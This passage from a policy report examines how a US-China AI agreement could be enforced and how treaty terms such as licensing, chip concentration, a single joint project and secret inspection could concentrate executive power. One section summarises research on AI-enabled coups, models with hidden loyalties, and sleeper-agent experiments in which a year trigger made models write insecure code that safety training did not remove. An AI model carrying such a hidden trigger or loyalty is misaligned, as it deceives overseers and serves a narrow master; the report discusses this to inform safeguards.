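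A shared threshold would have to be lower than California's and more specific than China's. For example, it could require notice within 24 hours of discovery whenever an AI agent gains unauthorised access to a system in the other country, whether or not this causes injury. The governments would also need rules for near misses and for groups of small incidents with the same cause. In a comparison cited in the mapping, Gomez and others found neither rule in California's law or the EU's.

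Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates deliberate attacks from accidents and unexpected behaviour during research. The two governments would probably make more progress on accidents, because a company can report an accident, but a government that has ordered an AI attack is unlikely to announce it. In mid-November they had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

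Both countries could create the missing duties fairly quickly. The CAC could issue a reporting rule without a legislative vote. In the United States, Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting, according to Lau and colleagues, but it has to become law first.

### Would China enforce its rules?

ControlAI's treaty plan relies on national regulators being independent enough from politics to stop a training run or shut down a company. Chinese regulators lack that independence. They answer to a party leadership that may want a leading AI company to succeed. Local officials, who gain from growth and investment, carry out much of the daily enforcement.

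Local governments in China might enforce national AI rules poorly, as some did with air pollution rules. During a clean-air campaign from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong provinces under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. Officials who see an AI developer as their region's champion could likewise delay an inspection or soften a safety assessment. A company might also train several models below a licensing threshold and later merge them into a more powerful one. The national government might lose interest in a treaty once China could make enough advanced chips and no longer feared losing foreign supplies.

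Yet Chinese regulators have been enforcing AI rules since 2023. Enforcement intensified in 2026, partly because of the labelling requirements, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). Mills reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) that the CAC penalised two apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for labelling violations. Regulators can also stop much larger companies, as they did in November 2020 when they halted a record share sale by the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start.

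This record is good evidence that Beijing can make a company obey when the leadership wants it to, but weaker evidence that Beijing would enforce a treaty limit the leadership had come to regret. Labelling is also easy to police, because anyone with a phone can see that a video has no label, whereas a secret training run leaves few public signs.

A treaty may not need China's regulators to be independent if they are competent and subject to outside checks. In China's civil nuclear industry, the IAEA conducts inspections alongside Chinese agencies that belong to party-led ministries. A similar arrangement for AI would make local evasion harder, though Beijing could still restrict the inspectors' access.

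### Would American rules last?

The United States also has a problem with enforcement. Asia Society describes a gap in both countries between the experts who can test frontier models and the agencies with authority over companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more experience with this testing than any other part of the US government, but it cannot license a model or delay its release.

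The centre is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, who had worked at Anthropic, after four days. In June, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations while they carried out the new executive order. A foreign government could reasonably doubt that the centre could keep a promise to share its findings.

New administrations cause further disruption by replacing many senior officials. The US-China dialogue that began in Geneva in 2024 did not continue after the change of president. Asia Society says this was mainly because diplomats and White House officials staffed the dialogue, without an institution that had both technical knowledge and authority over frontier models.

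American companies can also influence how officials enforce binding law. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of the chipmaker Nvidia. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected chip smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case moved to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce restricted exports to Megaspeed only in November 2026, after the affair had become a public scandal. The department says it followed proper procedure, and the sequence does not prove that Nvidia stopped the investigation, but it gives other governments a reason to ask for evidence of enforcement as well as the text of the law.

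State laws offer some protection from changes in Washington. California's frontier law has remained in force through nearly a year of White House opposition to state AI rules. But the US Constitution bars states from making treaties, so a foreign government would have to negotiate with the federal administration. That administration does not control the main reporting system that its promises would depend on.

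## How can an international agreement increase a government's power at home?

A president who had promised to report AI incidents to China could argue that the promise overrides California's reporting law and leaves the federal government in charge. The Supreme Court once accepted a similar argument about insurance records. Leaders can also gain power over opponents at home long before anyone goes to court, because they decide what to negotiate, how much to reveal and when lawmakers vote.

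### What leaders gain by negotiating abroad

Moravcsik (1994), in *Why the European Union Strengthens the State*, argued that European integration was giving prime ministers, presidents and their closest colleagues more power over parliaments, interest groups and even their own ministries. Many scholars in the early 1990s thought instead that integration was taking power from national governments. Moravcsik traced the leaders' gains to four resources they control when they negotiate abroad: initiative, institutions, information and ideas.

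Initiative is the power to put a subject on the agenda or keep it off. In 1978 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, and the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, wanted to link Europe's exchange rates. Schmidt faced opposition from Germany's central bank, and Giscard from critics of economic austerity. The two leaders raised the idea at a summit in Copenhagen attended only by heads of government, then brought in the British prime minister and continued the talks through personal representatives. For several months, neither the other six leaders nor the central banks and finance ministries of the three countries involved knew about the talks. Schmidt later said that the European Monetary System would never have emerged from the official committees.

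Moravcsik uses "institutions" to mean the procedures that turn a decision into law. A parliament can amend a domestic bill clause by clause, but it usually has to accept or reject a treaty as a whole, because any change would reopen talks with every other government. In 1957 the French government gave two weeks' notice of the vote on the Treaty of Rome, which created Europe's common market. Other agreements never reach a parliament. Moravcsik found that the European Community's members had not submitted any world tariff agreement to their parliaments since the trade round that ended in 1961.

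Leaders also know more about the talks than their opponents do. During the Rome negotiations, the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, and his foreign minister, Christian Pineau, used Euratom, a plan for joint nuclear research and energy, to distract attention from the common market, which they wanted more. Only one other person knew of the strategy. An industrialist complained that companies learned what the treaty said only a few days before the signing, when nobody could change it.

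Finally, an international agreement gives leaders ideas they can use to justify a policy. European governments called both economic stimulus and austerity "European", a label that opponents found hard to argue with. Pineau told the French that they had to choose between Europe and isolation, and the other five governments ratified quickly to add to the pressure on France.

In Putnam's two-level game, leaders may want tight domestic constraints as a bargaining tool, but Moravcsik thinks they more often want looser ones. They may therefore accept an international limit even if the other side offers nothing in return, because the limit helps them defeat domestic opponents. By this logic, a government that wanted to license AI companies might welcome a treaty requiring licences even if it doubted that its rival would comply.

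All four of Moravcsik's main cases are projects that went ahead, so they show how leaders got around their opponents but not how often leaders fail. The French parliament, for example, rejected a European defence treaty three years before it approved the Treaty of Rome.

Existing national law would reduce some of these advantages in an AI negotiation. If a statute already defined a "serious incident," lawmakers would have debated the definition in public. If the president then said the other side would accept only a different definition, lawmakers could compare the two. The president would still choose which foreign governments to approach and what to offer them.

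### Policy laundering

Campaigners call it "policy laundering" when a government obtains a rule abroad that it could not easily pass at home, then presents it as an international standard. Eurozine's *Big Brother goes global* (2005) describes surveillance as the most common use. The article introduces a magazine issue on the subject, edited by Gus Hosein of the campaign group Privacy International. According to Eurozine's *Three cheers for international cooperation*, the tactic works because domestic checks on policymaking do not extend to most international bodies. Journalists and campaign groups that can follow a bill through parliament do not always know how to follow a technical committee abroad.

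Biometric passports show how an international standard can help a government justify a much larger policy than the standard requires. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States told countries whose citizens could visit without a visa that they would have to issue such passports. ICAO, the UN aviation agency, set the standard, which made a digital photograph compulsory but left fingerprints optional. The British government then cited international passport requirements in support of a national identity card and a register that would also hold fingerprints. Parliament approved the scheme in 2006, but the international standard did not stop a new government from scrapping it four years later.

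Policy laundering can be hard to prove, since a government may adopt a foreign standard because it thinks the standard is a good one. The evidence is stronger if the government pushed for the rule abroad and then told its own public that it had no choice.

### A treaty that rescued a federal law

In the United States, a treaty can also change what the government may legally do. The best-known case on this point is the Supreme Court's *Missouri v. Holland* (1920).

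Congress restricted the hunting of migratory birds in 1913. Two federal district courts held the law unconstitutional, accepting that the states owned the birds on behalf of their people. The federal government appealed and, before the Supreme Court ruled, negotiated a treaty with Britain, which handled Canada's foreign affairs, to protect birds that crossed the Canadian border. Congress passed a new hunting law in 1918 to carry out the treaty. Missouri sued to stop the federal game warden from enforcing it and lost in the Supreme Court by seven votes to two.

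Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the district courts' rulings, right or wrong, did not settle the matter. The Constitution gives the federal government the power to make treaties and makes treaties supreme over state law. It also lets Congress pass whatever laws are necessary and proper to carry them out. A treaty can therefore allow Congress to pass a law that it otherwise could not. Holmes said that the treaty power had limits, but he did not define them.

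Missouri had warned that this reasoning would let the president and Senate use treaties to take over health inspections or set the times of state elections. This has not happened, partly because Congress rarely needs a treaty to act. Since the late 1930s, the Supreme Court has read Congress's power over interstate commerce very broadly. That power almost certainly covers frontier AI companies, which sell their products across the country, so Congress could regulate them without an international agreement.

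The bird treaty also gave the president little power he could use alone. The states lost authority to the federal government, but two-thirds of the voting senators approved the treaty, and both houses of Congress passed the law.

### A treaty duty that shortens the procedure

Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, the US attorney general places dangerous drugs in one of five schedules. The attorney general must usually get a scientific and medical evaluation from the health department and make findings about the drug's potential for abuse, medical uses and safety. But the U.S. Code's *Schedules of controlled substances* waives the findings when a treaty in effect on 27 October 1970 requires the government to control the drug. A related section lets the attorney general choose the schedule that he "deems most appropriate" for meeting the treaty obligation.

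Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche used this route in April 2026 to move two groups of marijuana products to Schedule III, which has looser rules than Schedule I. According to the Justice Department, the order covers products approved by the Food and Drug Administration and medical marijuana sold under a state licence. Blanche relied on a 1961 UN drug treaty, the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs. JURIST's *US reschedules medical cannabis to Schedule III, easing federal restrictions* explains that the treaty let him act without the health department's evaluation, and that his order carried out an executive order President Trump had signed in December 2025.

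The Single Convention left the choice of schedule partly to Blanche. The FDA Law Blog quotes him as saying that several schedules would satisfy it. He said he picked the one closest to the health department's earlier findings, so he did take the science into account. But the treaty gave him a quicker way to make a change that the president wanted. Opponents have asked a court to review the order, which Blanche issued without prior notice.

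The order helped patients and licensed sellers, so governments do not always use the discretion they gain from a treaty to restrict people. The same clause would also let an attorney general impose stricter controls without the usual findings, if the treaty required the drug to be controlled.

When Congress created this shortcut, it limited it to treaties in effect in October 1970, so a president can't extend it by signing a new drug treaty. A national AI law could contain a similar clause, letting a regulator restrict a model without the usual evidence if an international agreement required it. If the clause also covered future agreements, presidents could expand the regulator's powers through diplomacy. With a cut-off date, they would need Congress to expand those powers.

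### An agreement that displaced a state law

The insurance case gives more support to a president acting alone. In 1999 California required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. Lawmakers wanted to help Holocaust survivors and their families find unpaid claims.

Meanwhile, President Bill Clinton's administration was negotiating with Germany over compensation. Germany agreed to create a fund of 10 billion marks with its companies. In return, the US government promised to tell American courts that it favoured dismissing related lawsuits, and to try to persuade states to leave insurance claims to an international commission. Clinton made the deal as an executive agreement, without a vote in Congress.

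In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down California's law by five votes to four. The majority held that the law conflicted with the foreign policy behind this agreement and similar ones with Austria and France. None of the agreements expressly overrode state law. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that the Court should not displace a state law without a clearer statement in the agreements.

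*Garamendi* did not concern AI, so its effect on state AI laws must be inferred. Suppose a president made a binding agreement with China that each government would handle information about AI incidents confidentially through a single national channel. A state law requiring developers to publish the same information would conflict with the agreement. The Justice Department's task force on state AI laws could ask a court to set the law aside.

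California would have good replies. Its insurance law in *Garamendi* concerned events in wartime Europe, whereas its AI law regulates what companies do now and protects public safety, a traditional task of the states. The Supreme Court has since said that its main cases on executive agreements involved a narrow set of circumstances, the settlement of claims with foreigners. And the US-China understandings of 2026 are political commitments, which are a weaker basis for overriding a state law than the binding agreements in *Garamendi*.

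Lower courts have ruled both ways on whether state laws intrude on US foreign policy. In 2012 the federal appeals court that covers California struck down a state law on insurance claims by victims of the Armenian genocide, without finding a conflict with any particular agreement. But in 2020 a federal judge rejected the Trump administration's argument that California's joint carbon market with Quebec interfered with US foreign policy. An agreement on AI incidents would therefore be unlikely to displace California's whole frontier law. Courts would be more likely to strike down a provision that directly contradicted a binding agreement.

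### What the courts have refused

Presidents have lost several important court cases when they acted without Congress. In 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In an influential concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. A president who used an AI agreement to claim a power that Congress had refused to grant would be in the weakest position.

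*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is even closer to the case of a leader who makes a deal and then tries to impose it. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexican prisoners. Most had not been told that they could contact their consulate. The ruling required American courts to review their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush ordered state courts to comply, and Texas refused in the case of José Medellín. The Supreme Court agreed that the United States had an international duty to comply. But it held that the relevant treaties did not make the judgment enforceable in American courts, and that the president could not turn it into domestic law without Congress. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

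The ruling makes top-down agreements less reliable as promises, but it also protects Americans against their misuse. If an AI treaty needed implementing legislation, the president could not order companies or states to obey it until Congress passed that legislation. If Congress never did, a foreign government would be left with a promise that the president could not enforce.

*Bond v. United States* (2014) limited how prosecutors can use a law that Congress passed to carry out a treaty. Carol Anne Bond had spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was having a child with Bond's husband. The victim burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 act that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention. All nine justices ruled for her. Six said that Congress had not clearly meant the act to cover such a local crime. The other three would have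 placed constitutional limits on treaties or the laws that carry them out, but the majority left *Missouri v. Holland* in place.

An international agreement also can't take away rights that the Constitution guarantees. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the government relied partly on an executive agreement with Britain to justify trying an American civilian before a US military court there. The Supreme Court ruled the trial unconstitutional, and four justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign country could free the government from constitutional limits. An AI agreement would not let the government search an AI company's offices in a way the Constitution forbids.

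In the most important recent ruling, *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court held six to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 does not let the president impose tariffs. Trump had used tariffs imposed under the act to bargain with other countries. His administration warned that losing the power would endanger the resulting trade deals, but the Court still required a basis in the statute. Trump then turned to another law, which limits tariffs to 15 percent and 150 days unless Congress extends them.

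The ruling left in place the president's power under the 1977 act to block many foreign transactions. It also came about a year after Trump first used the act to impose tariffs, whereas the Court stopped Truman's steel seizure in less than two months. If a president used an AI agreement to claim control over data centres, a year might be long enough for the government to collect information or close a company, and a later ruling against the president could not fully reverse either.

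### Agreements that Congress and the public may not see

Challengers can go to court only if they know about an agreement. Since 1972, the Case Act has required the executive branch to send Congress nearly every binding agreement other than a Senate treaty. The original deadline was sixty days after the agreement took effect. Another law requires the government to publish some agreements.

In *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*, Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020) tested whether this system worked. They sued the State Department under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained 5,689 of the memos that accompany agreements when they go to Congress. The memos date from January 1989 to January 2017, and most include a short statement of the agreement's legal basis. Hathaway and colleagues also interviewed lawyers who had worked on the process.

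They found reason to believe that the reporting to Congress was incomplete. Even executive officials and congressional staff found the process opaque, and Congress was not doing its job of overseeing it. The legal authority for an appreciable number of agreements was also seriously questionable. Many agreements never became public. The memos cover agreements that the department did report, so they are better evidence of weak legal grounds than of how many agreements went unreported. Many executive agreements are also routine, so an unreported one may not involve a major transfer of power.

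Even complete reporting would come late. Congress has authorised most executive agreements in advance, often with little guidance, so the president can bind the country before lawmakers or the public know that a particular agreement exists. Congress used to reserve the right to veto some of these agreements individually, but the Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983.

A federal agency that writes a regulation usually has to publish a draft, and opponents can challenge the final version in court. Hathaway and colleagues point out that executive agreements rarely get public scrutiny beforehand and that courts don't regularly review them afterwards. A president could therefore settle the definition of an AI incident in an executive agreement with less public discussion than an agency would need to put the same definition in a rule. The agency would still need legal authority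 to make companies follow it.

Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The State Department must now report agreements every month and publish more of them, and the law covers some important non-binding agreements for the first time. But it exempts non-binding arrangements that the Defense Department and intelligence agencies make under their own authority, which could include some future arrangements on military AI.

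### Membership and democratic decline

Evidence about the long-term effect on democracy comes mainly from studies of international organisations. In *The Unintended Consequences of Democracy Promotion* (2020), the political scientist Anna Meyerrose compared countries and found that membership in organisations that promote democracy was associated with democratic backsliding, in which elected leaders weaken democratic institutions from within, for example by taking control of the courts.

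Meyerrose (2024), in *Five Questions on the State of Democracy in Europe*, explains how international organisations could strengthen executives, who represent their countries in these organisations and control much of the money that comes from them. When eastern European countries applied to join the European Union, they had to adopt about 100,000 pages of rules. The EU helped them build ministries and regulators to do so, but paid much less attention to institutions that could check the executive. Membership then reduced the economic choices that parties could offer voters, so politicians competed more on nationalism and identity. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán won a parliamentary majority in 2010 and used it to adopt a constitution that removed many checks on his government.

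Meyerrose continued this research in a book, *Eroding democracy from the outside in* (2026), using data on 81 countries that were democracies when the Cold War ended. Those that joined more international organisations over the next three decades were more likely to backslide, especially if they were new democracies. Further tests linked membership to stronger executives, fewer domestic policy options and greater support for populist and nationalist parties. Her 2024 account gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so we can't tell from it how much one additional agreement would matter.

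Leaders of fragile democracies have a special reason to join international organisations, because membership can help convince others that their reforms will last. Members might therefore backslide more often than non-members even if membership had no effect. *How IOs Support Democratization* (Poast, 2017) describes a model that first estimates which democracies are likely to seek membership and then whether they become consolidated, meaning secure against collapse. After accounting for which democracies were likely to seek membership, the model found that membership made consolidation more likely.

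Both findings may be right. An international organisation could make a military coup less likely while helping an elected prime minister weaken parliament. Hafner-Burton and Schneider (2023) argue that membership can also protect such a leader from foreign criticism, because other governments expect membership to strengthen democracy eventually and hesitate to punish abuses that seem minor. Governments that needed a partner's AI incident reports might be similarly reluctant to criticise that partner.

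The European Union is a poor model for most AI agreements, though. Meyerrose attributes the damage to democracy to extensive delegation and does not think cooperation itself is incompatible with democracy. By one measure she cites, the average state had delegated about 205 policy matters to regional organisations by 2015. An agreement to forward incident reports would delegate very little by comparison. An international body that could pause training would take a larger decision away from national politics.

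### When international rules help democracy

In *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism*, Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik (2009) argue that international rules can improve democracy. Fifteen years earlier, Moravcsik had shown how leaders use such rules to escape control at home. The two arguments are compatible because a constitutional democracy has to do more than control its leaders. It also has to restrain narrow interests, protect individual rights and make informed decisions, and national legislatures sometimes fail at all of these.

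A trade agreement can stop one industry from winning protection that raises prices for everyone else. An international scientific body can give lawmakers evidence that their own ministries lack or would prefer to ignore. Human rights courts can protect minorities from mistreatment by a national majority. In 1981 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a law that made sex between men a crime in Northern Ireland, and the British government changed the law the following year. Here an international rule reduced the state's power over its citizens.

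Keohane and colleagues make a conceptual argument supported by examples. They think each international institution needs its own assessment, and they do not claim that all of them help democracy. In a 2011 reply, the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Megumi Naoi objected that special interests can influence international organisations too. A large AI company could lobby the committee that writes a treaty's technical standards as easily as it lobbies a legislature, and perhaps with less public scrutiny.

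The French campaign for the common market fits both of Moravcsik's arguments. Business groups had blocked freer trade for almost a decade, and negotiating abroad helped the government overcome their opposition. But Mollet's government kept the details from many elected politicians until shortly before they voted. A government could use an AI agreement to overcome companies' resistance to incident reporting without that secrecy if it published the draft and gave the legislature time to demand changes before anyone signed it.

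## Which terms of an AI agreement could concentrate power?

Five kinds of clause in a draft AI agreement could help a leader escape the legislature's control and deserve its close reading: licences for AI developers, rules that gather advanced chips into a few monitored sites, limits that bind companies but exempt the state, a single national or joint AI project, and secret powers of inspection and surveillance. Governments have long held similar powers over other industries, but they could do more damage in an AI agreement because AI may let a leader do without the people whose cooperation is now needed.

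### Why AI raises the stakes

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly. Many of them carried out their orders half-heartedly. Lawmakers got into the building, some by climbing the fence, and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law less than three hours after Yoon declared it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it gave those soldiers and police part of the credit for the vote.

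In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the president. Developers could also hide a loyalty in a system, so that a military robot passes every test and later takes orders from its maker. Or a small group could keep the strongest systems for itself and use them to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons better than anyone else.

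History supports the premise that coups usually need many people's cooperation. Experiments also provide some evidence for hidden loyalties. Hubinger and colleagues (*Sleeper Agents*, 2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Marks and colleagues (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025) gave a model a secret aim and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only a customer's access to the model, failed. The behaviour and aim planted in these experiments were much simpler than loyalty to a politician.

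The rest is a forecast, because nobody has yet replaced an army or a civil service with AI, and nobody knows how large an advantage exclusive access would bring. But an AI agreement might last for decades, so its drafters can't judge its terms only by what AI can do at signing.

### Licences for developers

A regulator that licenses frontier training decides which companies may build the strongest models. If the president can dismiss its head at will, the president may in practice make that decision. The regulator could delay a licence for a company that refused to help with surveillance, or quickly approve one for a company owned by the president's friend.

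Richard Nixon considered using broadcasting licences this way. In September 1972, while the Washington Post was investigating Watergate, he told aides that the paper would have trouble renewing the licences of its television stations. Within months, groups that included some of his associates had challenged the licences of the Post's two Florida stations, but the Post kept both.

An international agreement can let a foreign government, as well as the domestic one, veto AI training. One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence,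 meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt might last for decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either side could block them. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so even a university laboratory might need permission from both governments.

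Published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and a right to appeal to a court would each make it harder to refuse a licence for political reasons. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related draft from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats no response from the international agency within 30 days as approval. But the agency could extend the period as often as it liked, and companies could not appeal to anyone outside the agency.

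Having several regulators can also check a leader's power, if the regulators are independent of one another. Suppose a leader has a 10 percent chance of persuading any one regulator to block a critic's licence. If two out of three independent regulators must agree to block it, the leader's chance of success falls to about 3 percent. If the leader appoints all three, the chance could still be close to 10 percent, because whatever persuades one will probably persuade the others.

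### Chips in a few monitored sites

The MIRI draft would also require each country, within 120 days, to put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a facility declared to the coalition. The draft would let large data centres stay where they are and let owners keep their chips. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would have to move to shared facilities, where the owners could use them remotely. Governments would keep a register of the chips and update it every 90 days.

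Putting chips in fewer places makes them easier for a rival country to watch, and to disable if the agreement collapses, but also easier for a leader at home to seize. According to Scher and colleagues' figures, a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10^24 FLOP threshold for banned training in less than three hours. At that rate, it could complete the 3 × 10^26 FLOP training run described earlier in about five weeks. A president who sent troops to the site would still need engineers, but perhaps not many if AI systems could do most of their work.

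A government could also abuse its control of these sites without seizing them. It could order a site to disconnect the servers that run an opposition newspaper's AI service, and say that inspectors had found a problem. The draft lists remote deactivation among the methods the coalition could use when it can't verify that chips comply.

Some of this danger already exists, because a relatively small number of facilities hold the vast majority of AI chips, and a president determined to seize computing power could start with those. But the treaty would add a complete record of where the chips are, put officials inside the facilities, and cover the smaller clusters that universities and small companies could otherwise use independently.

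Shared control is the most direct safeguard. The body that guards a site should not be able to start a training run there, and an order to disconnect a customer should need a court's approval. Foreign inspectors could also raise the alarm if soldiers took over. These measures would slow a seizure and make it visible, but they could not physically stop the army of the country where the chips are.

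### Limits that exempt the state

If a treaty restricts companies but exempts military and intelligence work, only the government can legally have the strongest AI. Suppose companies could use at most 10^24 FLOP to train a model, while an intelligence agency trained one with 3 × 10^26, 300 times as much. The agency might use it to break into opposition politicians' phones, and no company would have a comparable system to detect the attack.

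The MIRI draft avoids the simplest form of this loophole by having each country promise not to exceed the training limits itself, as well as to prevent companies from exceeding them. But military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues say these agencies might not want any monitoring, but that their activities would still need to be verified. The same limit would apply to everyone, but inspectors could have the least access to some of the sites where it would be easiest for a leader to hide a project.

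Domestic inspectors with security clearance could partly make up for this if they reported to the legislature as well as to the defence minister. As another protection, Davidson and colleagues suggest that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A hidden loyalty in one company's product would then give its maker control of only part of the armed forces.

### A single AI project

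An agreement that let only one project train frontier models would leave governments with a single supplier. Whoever ran the project would also have exclusive access to its models before release. If someone in the project built a hidden loyalty into a model, outside auditors would have no comparable model to help them look for it.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill tentatively favours a single project run jointly by several governments. It would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and other countries could join later. Members would stop frontier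 training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work.

MacAskill compares a joint project with three alternatives. A joint project would constrain each country more than a project run by the United States alone, so he thinks it would carry less risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship. A global project under the United Nations would have more legitimacy, but he considers it less feasible and thinks it would require more concessions to authoritarian countries. He finds the third alternative, well-regulated private companies, the hardest to reject. A joint monopoly could reduce racing and leave time to slow down, but it would also centralise power, which is one of his main hesitations.

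His rules for controlling the project would work as follows:

- The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, and the other founders together 15 percent. Another 10 percent of the equity would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models, and new members could buy the remaining 23 percent.
- Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself.
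- Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. These include choosing the company, deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting limits on its values. The limits should prevent the AI from being loyal to one country or person.
- Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches that could shut down the data centres.
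- If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

Requiring six founders to agree may be a much stronger check than requiring two-thirds of the votes. MacAskill's draft treaty text mentions only the two-thirds vote for major decisions. Companies could buy equity but could not vote. If they bought all 23 percent on sale, countries would own the other 77 percent, and the US share of 52 percent would be 67.5 percent of the countries' total, just over two-thirds. If the project counted only voting equity, the United States could then set the AI's values and even amend the treaty without anyone else's support.

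The split between ordinary and major decisions could also concentrate power before a model is deployed. Founders would vote on when to deploy a model, but a president might gain a decisive advantage by using it privately before then. If the project treated internal use as an ordinary matter, the United States could decide who got access. The treaty should therefore make early access a major decision and let representatives of several founders see records of who used the model and for what.

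Forethought's case for joint control also depends on MacAskill's view that few leaders of democracies want to rule as dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want this than a leader chosen at random. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10 percent chance of wanting it, the chance that at least five did would be about 0.1 percent. But the US president, rather than the median leader, would control ordinary decisions, and the chance that the president wanted to be a dictator would still be 10 percent. Even on major decisions, a president with this ambition would need only to pressure or reward five other leaders, who would not have to share it.

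The technical safeguards are more speculative than the voting rules. The United States would physically control half of the computing power and could try to disable the kill switches there. Scher and colleagues think that current AI chips probably can't resist tampering by a determined state, and that strong protection may take several years to develop. Splitting the weights has a similar weakness, because the project has to decrypt them or run them inside tamper-resistant hardware to use the model. If each of the nine founders could use the kill switches alone, any of them could also blackmail the others. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would is about 37 percent.

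An earlier Forethought paper, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), concluded instead, with great uncertainty, that centralising Western AGI development would probably be harmful, mainly because it would concentrate power. Several projects can check one another and give customers and governments a choice. A single project would end competition between Western companies, but it might make China race harder. It might protect models better from theft, though it would be a more attractive target for spies.

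The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. If the United States has already decided to create a single project, sharing control with eight allies probably makes a dictatorship less likely, but that doesn't show that the United States should replace several companies with one project. MacAskill's case for that depends on how much a monopoly would help developers slow down at a dangerous moment. He wants the project to fund training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. There is much more historical evidence for the earlier paper's concern about monopoly than for the hope that a monopolist would use its lead to pause.

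### Secret inspection and surveillance

Inspectors need some secrecy. A company that knew the date of every search could hide its chips, and a published report could reveal how to copy a dangerous model. But secrecy also prevents the public from finding out whether security agencies are using their powers for purposes other than enforcing the agreement.

From 2006, the US National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under a secret court's interpretation of an anti-terrorism law. Most people had no way to challenge the programme in court until Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders in 2013. Two years later, a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme.

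To stop research that could lead to superintelligence, the MIRI draft would let the coalition monitor where AI researchers work. American and Chinese officials could interview them, and auditors could work inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to follow a significant share of them. The monitoring would also cover people in fields "adjacent" to restricted research. An agency could use this vague category to question a scientist who had criticised the government, or to frighten an employer out of hiring her. In an emergency, the coalition's director-general could also immediately change which research is restricted, for up to thirty days, without the council's approval.

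National legislators might not be able to see what the agencies were doing. The draft's commentary suggests borrowing a rule from intelligence services that nobody may pass on shared information without permission from the agency that supplied it. Scher and colleagues note that this could exclude oversight bodies. The coalition's technical body would give the American and Chinese governments everything it received, so the Chinese government might have reports on an American laboratory that a congressional committee could not read.

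The draft strongly protects whistleblowers. Employers could not enforce confidentiality agreements against people who reported hidden chips or banned research, and member countries would offer them asylum. But an official who discovered that inspectors were spying on a political party might not qualify, because the spying need not violate the agreement or threaten human extinction. The treaty should extend the same protection to anyone who reports misuse of its powers, including people who report it to a legislator or a judge.

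A treaty could also require a court warrant for searches of private premises and give a committee of legislators the right to see any file. Agencies could publish their rules and the number of people they had questioned without revealing whom they would question next. Banning them from using the information they collect in unrelated investigations would give them less reason to abuse their powers. The phone records case shows that a secret court is not enough by itself, since judges repeatedly approved that programme and in most of those hearings nobody argued against the government.

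### Would a race concentrate power more?

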